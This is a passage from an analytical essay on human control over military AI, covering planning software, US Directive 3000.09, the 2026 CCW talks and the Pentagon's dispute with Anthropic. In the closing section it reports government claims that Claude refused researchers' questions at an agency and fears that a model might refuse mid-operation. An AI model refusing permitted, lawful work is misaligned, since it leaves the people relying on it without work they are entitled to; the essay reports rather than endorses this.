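Neither condition requires a person to have approved every shot or predicted every method, so a surprising plan can meet both. Suppose a commander intends to stop supplies from reaching an enemy garrison for three days, with as little harm to civilians as possible. She expects her staff to propose destroying a bridge. The planning system proposes jamming satellite navigation along the supply road for three nights, because the enemy's drivers are new to the region and will get lost in the forest. Nobody on the staff had thought of this, and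 it serves her purpose better than destroying the bridge would have.

To test for tracking, the staff has to ask what the software would have proposed if the facts had been different. For example, ambulances from nearby villages may depend on the same navigation signal. The staff can add that fact to the data and run the software again. If the software still proposes the same plan without a warning, it responds to the commander's military reasons but not to her concern for civilians. The plan then fails the condition even if nobody is harmed because the ambulance drivers happen to know the roads. The staff could fix this by adding civilian users of the signal to the data or by assigning an officer to check for them, since the system includes people and procedures as well as software.

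Tracing depends on the commander and her staff. She meets the condition if she knows that the software may propose electronic attacks and that jamming spreads beyond the road, and accepts that she will answer for the results. A lieutenant who glances at the plan and approves it without knowing how far the jamming reaches does not meet the condition, even though he is in the loop.

A weapon can also meet one condition and fail the other. The Russians who launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia may well have understood the weapons, which would satisfy tracing. But a program that recognises propane tanks can't respond to people sheltering nearby, so the drones fail tracking.

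Much of this theory depends on which reasons count as "relevant". A system that faithfully followed a brutal commander's wishes would track reasons, but bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but commanders, lawyers and designers may disagree about what those are, and the theory has no threshold for how responsive a system must be. It works better as a list of questions than as a pass-or-fail test. The questions are easier to apply to a planning system than to a weapon, because staff can rerun a plan with changed facts before anyone gets hurt.

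### Does delegating the plan differ from delegating the attack?

If software decides which enemy company to ambush and where, and soldiers do the shooting, the soldiers can stop when the enemy raises his hands, but perhaps nobody has asked whether the ambush was worth fighting. If a commander chooses the company and the place, and drones choose whom to shoot, a person has considered that question, but nobody is there to notice the raised hands.

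The objections about dignity and surrender apply mostly to delegating the attack. Delegating the plan risks losing human judgement about whether the killing serves a purpose that justifies it. That loss is easier to correct, because people can review a plan before approving it, while a drone in flight may attack without approval. But it can affect many more attacks.

A plan also determines which of the army's own soldiers will be in danger. If the software proposes winning a battle by leaving 30 soldiers in an exposed village as bait, they may fairly ask why, and "the alternative scored lower" is a poor answer. Human commanders have sacrificed units too, but a commander who adopts a machine's plan owes those soldiers a reason that she understands and accepts herself.

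A creative plan can also weaken human judgement during the attack. A soldier ordered to shell an empty village will know something is wrong if he sees washing on the lines. But if he is ordered to hold a road junction until noon, and the reason is found only in the software's calculations, he cannot tell which new facts would make the order pointless or wrong. Delegating the plan is safe only if the order states its assumptions, so that the people carrying it out can report when one proves false.

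These differences shrink if approval is only a formality. A staff that approves a machine's plan in seconds and gives it to autonomous weapons to carry out has delegated both decisions, even if it officially labels them human decisions.

### Dividing decisions between people and machines

Few participants in this debate want machines to decide everything or nothing. The compromises differ in where they draw the line.

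| Dividing line | Left to machines | Kept by people |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Attacks on missiles, drones and equipment | Attacks aimed at people |
| Place | High altitude and open sea | Towns and close combat |
| Purpose | Stopping an incoming attack | Starting an attack |
| Level | Tactical choices | Strategic choices |

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The rule is easy to state, and it answers most of the dignity objection because objects have no dignity to violate. But it protects people less well than it seems to, because attacks on objects can also kill people. A truck has a driver, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people although its target was an object. The ban would need a second rule that keeps weapons that target objects away from places where civilians are likely to be.

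Ramos bases his limit on location, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse their sensors. Yet the USS Vincennes was at sea when it shot down an airliner, in a part of the Persian Gulf with civilian air traffic above it. The number of civilians present is therefore what matters, and it can change within minutes.

The argument from speed supports limiting autonomy to defence, since a defender cannot choose when a missile arrives. This limit also makes accidental escalation less likely. Defensive weapons still kill by mistake, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, and an army can use a missile shield to protect an invasion. Intercepting attack drones is probably the best candidate for full autonomy, because the target carries no crew and a missed interception may kill people. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors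 for this purpose, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the battery needs people only at the last step. Falling wreckage can kill people on the ground, so commanders would still have to limit where the interceptors may fly.

The division between tactics and strategy resembles the way armies already work, in which a commander states an intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In October 2026 an American F-22 pilot gave general tactical directions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight, and its software worked out how to follow them, according to Hindustan Times. The division works as long as tactical choices have only tactical effects. Suppose planning software withdraws a battalion from a border town to lure the enemy into a trap. The manoeuvre is tactical, but the inhabitants may flee, and an allied government that sees only a retreat may open peace talks. Creative plans, which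 have no track record, are especially likely to have such effects. A staff that divides decisions by level would have to classify each plan by its possible effects, not by the size of the unit carrying it out.

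## National and international rules on military AI decisions

The law of war applies to every attack, whether a person or a machine chose the target, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with plans written by software. The most detailed rules are the ones governments have written for their own armed forces, and the best known of these are American. Governments can change their own rules at any time.

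### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons, including those that an operator watches and can stop, and semi-autonomous weapons, which in the definition DefenseScoop (2023) quotes engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator". For example, a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

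The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many people read this as requiring a human in the loop. Before the directive was revised, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive banned no weapon and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revision kept that approach. A commander might satisfy the directive by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, then releasing a weapon that picks the individual vehicles.

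Neither version defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the omission was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. A ship's missile defence and a drone over a town do need different rules. But without a minimum level of judgment, it is very hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

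Breaking Defense describes two reviews of a new autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before units receive it. Under secretaries of defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon's testing, safeguards and legality. Early research does not need this approval. Cyber weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive either review "in cases of urgent military need".

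Only the Pentagon enforces the directive. Its officials can stop a programme, but nobody outside can insist on a review, and a victim's family can't sue under the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) took the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but considered it an inadequate response to the dangers.

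### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, holds commanders accountable for lawful use and respect for civil liberties, and orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. That is a guess about the administration's intentions, because the order to update the directive would also allow a modest revision.

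*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The bill would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment and the directive's reviews into law. It also specifies much of what the directive leaves vague. Operators would need a way to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records might have let the Pentagon say whether AI had played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq that it was asked about. The bill would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

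A law would be harder to undo than a directive, because the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. But the bill assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November Congress had still not agreed on a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

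### China, Russia, Britain and Austria

China told the UN talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected. If a weapon has to have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing. Nobody could recall the drones that Kokhanovskyy says attacked near Bakhmut, but there is no sign that they learned anything in flight, so they would be acceptable under that reading.

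Russia opposes a new treaty. It has argued for years that the law of war is already sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. It also insists on holding the talks in Geneva, where it has a veto.

Britain stated in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. In earlier rounds of the talks, it argued against a new treaty. Its main internal rule is Joint Service Publication 936, whose current version dates from November 2024. The Ministry of Defence enforces it, and it covers AI throughout defence, including software that does not fire weapons. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight".

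Austria wants a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It has led the UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject. Before the latest conference, it joined Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, whose manufacturers have moved quickly towards autonomy, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reports.

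The Cove reports that 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that "appropriate" does not, but diplomats could interpret either word loosely. The choice of word matters less than who applies it. Under the American and British rules, the ministry that wants the weapon also judges whether people have enough control over it. Under a treaty, other governments could at least allege a breach.

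### Prohibited and regulated weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2017. The group's draft is called the rolling text because the chair revises it after each session.

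The 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It then divides such weapons into two groups:

- **Prohibited weapons** cannot be used within the law of war at all, for example because nobody can predict or control their effects well enough to spare civilians.
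- **Regulated weapons** are all the others. States would have to keep human judgment and control suited to the circumstances, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an attack.

The prohibition adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, though it might be useful if it made states agree on which weapons those are. The limits on regulated weapons would change more. The same software may run a drone that hunts for trucks for ten minutes over an empty valley and one that hunts for a day over a city, and only the limits on area and duration distinguish the two uses. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the November conference but did not settle whether it would be binding.

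The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit more than the UN draft. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia would have broken several of these limits if its software did pick out the propane tanks. Under the UN draft, the same drone would probably count as a regulated weapon, and lawyers would have to argue about whether the limits placed on it were adequate.

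The Red Cross has a special role in promoting the law of war, and many governments listen to it, but it can't punish anyone. Its proposal would bind states only if they wrote it into a treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations on a binding text. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the last session ran past four in the morning of 21 November.

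The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two, and that states would decide at the end of the process (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). The group now has an agreed task of producing an instrument for the first time, but any state can still stop it from becoming a treaty in 2028, as it could have in 2026.

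Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, but Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for binding rules, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

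Opponents of binding rules have much less power in New York, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December.

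Two years earlier, 161 states in the same committee had supported a milder resolution that asked only for consultations, and three had opposed it. Support has held up while the request has become stronger. The main change is that the United States, which voted in favour in 2024, voted against in 2025 and 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the vote does not oblige any of the 163 states to act.

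States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where no single government could block it. Others did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But Russia, China and the United States never joined either of those treaties, and a ban without them would leave out the largest developers of autonomous weapons. Members might also withdraw, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did from the mine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. Supporters reply that the mine treaty still made mines disreputable and led to the destruction of tens of millions of them. Software is harder to count and destroy than mines, so other states would find it difficult to check whether a member was complying.

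### Which rules reach a planning system

Most of these rules apply only to weapons that act without a human decision. When a system recommends a plan, a person still makes the decision, at least formally, so those rules do not apply.

| Rule | A drone that chooses its own targets | Headquarters software that ranks targets | Software that drafts a course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | No |
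| UN draft text | Yes | Only if attacks follow without human intervention | Only if attacks follow without human intervention |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes | No | No |
| British publication 936 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1977 protocol's duty of precaution | Yes, through the people who use it | Yes, through the people who use it | Yes, through the people who use it |

The directive counts some software that makes recommendations as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, such as an aircraft's built-in targeting aid that points out possible targets to the crew. It excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a planning tool on a headquarters server.

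The UN draft could apply more broadly because it describes a combination of weapons and technology. Suppose a planning system assigns 40 trucks to 40 drones, and the drones attack without a person intervening. The planning system and drones together select and attack the targets, so the draft should cover both. If the army adds a lieutenant who must click "approve" for each truck, the same equipment probably falls outside the draft, even if he has only four seconds per click. If a rule depends on whether a person intervened, regardless of how well that person could judge, armies have an incentive to add an approval step that changes nothing.

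The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. Its signatories say they will train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Britain but neither Russia nor China. It isn't binding, and nobody checks compliance. NATO's principles for responsible use, first adopted in 2021, apply to all military AI and include exercising "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each ally is responsible for applying them to itself.

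American targeting doctrine comes closest to the daily work of a planning staff. The Joint Staff revised it in April 2026 but did not publish the revision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that the doctrine describes people as initiating actions in current practice and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report, also mentions a warning against depending too heavily on AI output without human control.

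The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the passage on autonomous systems, because the Pentagon was describing present practice and the passage comes from a chapter about the future. Still, the Pentagon committed itself to little with this assurance. Doctrine is guidance for commanders on how to do their job, and the chiefs who approved this version can replace it.

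### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to an army can set its own limits in the contract. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of the Maven system, wanted to keep its bans on the military using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

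Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should decide how the military used its software. It also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths.

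An army needs to know that its tools will work, and Anthropic is unelected. But a supplier can ordinarily refuse to sell its product for a use it doubts is safe, and the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon went further. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the department to exclude Anthropic's products from contractors' work as well. Anthropic sued in two courts and received opposite rulings.

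In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. She permanently blocked the designation. In *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI (2026) stresses that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system or add unwanted functions. The majority held that the Washington law requires no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did require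 malice. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

The government's evidence was modest. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that it was right.

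Anthropic has challenged the decision. In mid-November the California order still blocked one designation, and the other remained in force. Contractors must remove Claude from defence work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The June 2026 memorandum turns the Pentagon's side of the argument into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. A supplier that tries to forbid a use of its system now risks losing much of its government business.

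Even before that, contract terms were a weak limit, because each contract binds only one company's customer. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in late February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Such a term adds little, because it depends on rules like Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment but sets no minimum level of it. The Pentagon is also under orders to rewrite that directive.

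Anthropic's exceptions were stricter, but they did not cover planning. An officer could have asked Claude to rank targets or draft a course of action without breaching either exception, as long as people then decided on each attack.
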